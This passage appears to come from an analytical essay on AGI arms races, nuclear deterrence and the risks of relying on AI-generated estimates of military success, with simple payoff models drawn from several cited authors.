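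A leading state's promise not to dominate its rivals becomes convincing if the state would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. A ruined reputation probably wouldn't be enough, since a dominant state could get by without other countries' goodwill. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. A more conventional step would be for Congress to require the president to consult it before any first strike.

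Each idea has problems. The United States might seize the chips back, or grow so rich from AI that it no longer cared about losing them. A president might ignore Congress. Announcing special limits on AI weapons could alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

In the model, a leader that tries to dominate its rival always succeeds. If success were only likely, the leader's promise not to try would be more believable. Suppose the leader would gain 100 from domination and lose 300 from a failed attempt. If success were certain, it would take a penalty of at least 100 for breaking the promise to deter the leader. At a 90% chance of success, a penalty of 60 would be enough. At 70%, the leader would expect to lose by trying, so no penalty would be needed. A rival's secure nuclear weapons can therefore make the leader's promises easier to trust, which gives a leader that wants to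 be believed some reason to leave those weapons alone.

### Should a state race on uncertain odds?

The best argument for racing holds even if victory is uncertain. If losing would mean permanent domination by a hostile power, a state might make large sacrifices to raise its chance of avoiding that from 50% to 60%. Supporters also point out that AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They add that safety researchers need advanced AI systems to study, and may soon need them to do much of the research.

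Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a race would leave safety researchers less time with each system. Also, much of the researchers' work is testing whether a system is too dangerous to release, which is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind.

Even perfectly obedient AI wouldn't rule out a preventive war or misuse by its owners. Treaties and laws could help, but governments need time to negotiate them. Because of these risks, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race.

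With that change and their lower payoff for racing alone, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is then never worse than holding back, and it is better when the rival races, which seems to undermine their conclusion. They also expect extra benefits from cooperation, such as joint safety research, which these payoffs don't include.

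Their main answer is that a state's choice affects its rival's, because a government that sees the other side racing is more likely to race too. With the same payoffs, holding back is better if racing would make the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race. For example, if the rival had a 40% chance of racing against a state that held back, that chance would have to rise above 60% against a state that raced. This seems plausible for two wary governments that haven't yet committed themselves, but much less so for a rival that has already decided to race.

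Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, but they note that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, and racing makes extinction likely enough, a state might do better to let its rival win than to race.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that winning would be worth as much as supporters of racing think. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner won't rule the world. If the United States lost the race, it would be less able to fight distant wars, and its nuclear threats probably wouldn't stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. But it could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

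If AGI threatens to defeat deterrence, Goldstein and Salib expect nuclear states to take desperate measures. A state might set its missiles to launch automatically unless someone kept sending a coded signal to stop them. It might also hide a large stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, which could cause a nuclear winter even if no missile could reach its target. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the danger would be grave whoever won the race.

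The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A state that could lose the race and remain independent has much less reason to risk a catastrophe to win it, so protecting its nuclear forces may be a better use of resources than trying to finish first. The second half shows that a winner might have to survive a very dangerous period before it could benefit from its victory, but not that winning and losing would be equally bad.

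### When the estimate itself is wrong

Every calculation above depends on an estimate of the odds, and governments have often estimated them badly. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, observes that states have overestimated their chances of victory for as long as they have fought wars. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as enemy body counts and underestimated how long their opponents would keep fighting. In 2022, Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

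AI might do better than a human staff in some respects, since it could examine far more evidence and would have no desire for revenge. But Renic fears leaders will trust its estimates too much, especially when nobody can see how it reached them. AI can count tanks and aircraft more easily than it can measure morale or a population's willingness to suffer.

Rivals also need to allow for the chance that the system producing an estimate is wrong. Suppose a president uses an AI system that puts a first strike's chance of success at 99.9%, but there is a 5% chance that the system has made a basic error and the strike will fail. The real chance of success is then about 95%. Under Tan's condition, the prize needed to justify the strike rises from 2 to about 55.

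AI could create a further bias by producing more plans than any human staff. Suppose it proposes 100 plans, each with a 50% chance of success, and its estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The plan that looks best will appear to have about a 75% chance, because its chance was overestimated the most. A leader who always picks the most promising plan will therefore fail more often than the estimates suggest, even if the estimates are right on average. A fresh estimate of the chosen plan, by people or systems that had no part in choosing it, would remove much of this bias.

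In the just war tradition, a body of thought about when war is morally permissible, a state should fight only if it has a reasonable prospect of success. Renic points out that people have to decide what would count as success before AI can estimate the odds of it. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a good AI system would probably have correctly predicted a quick military victory, but the country then collapsed and slave markets appeared on its coast.

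The just war principle also requires a state to consider the people it would harm, including those on the other side. Tan's condition for a first strike counts only the attacker's losses. If the deaths caused by a successful strike counted as a loss of 500, the prize needed to justify a strike with a 99.9% chance of success would be about 502 instead of 2. Better odds from AI could barely reduce that figure, because a successful strike would still kill those people.
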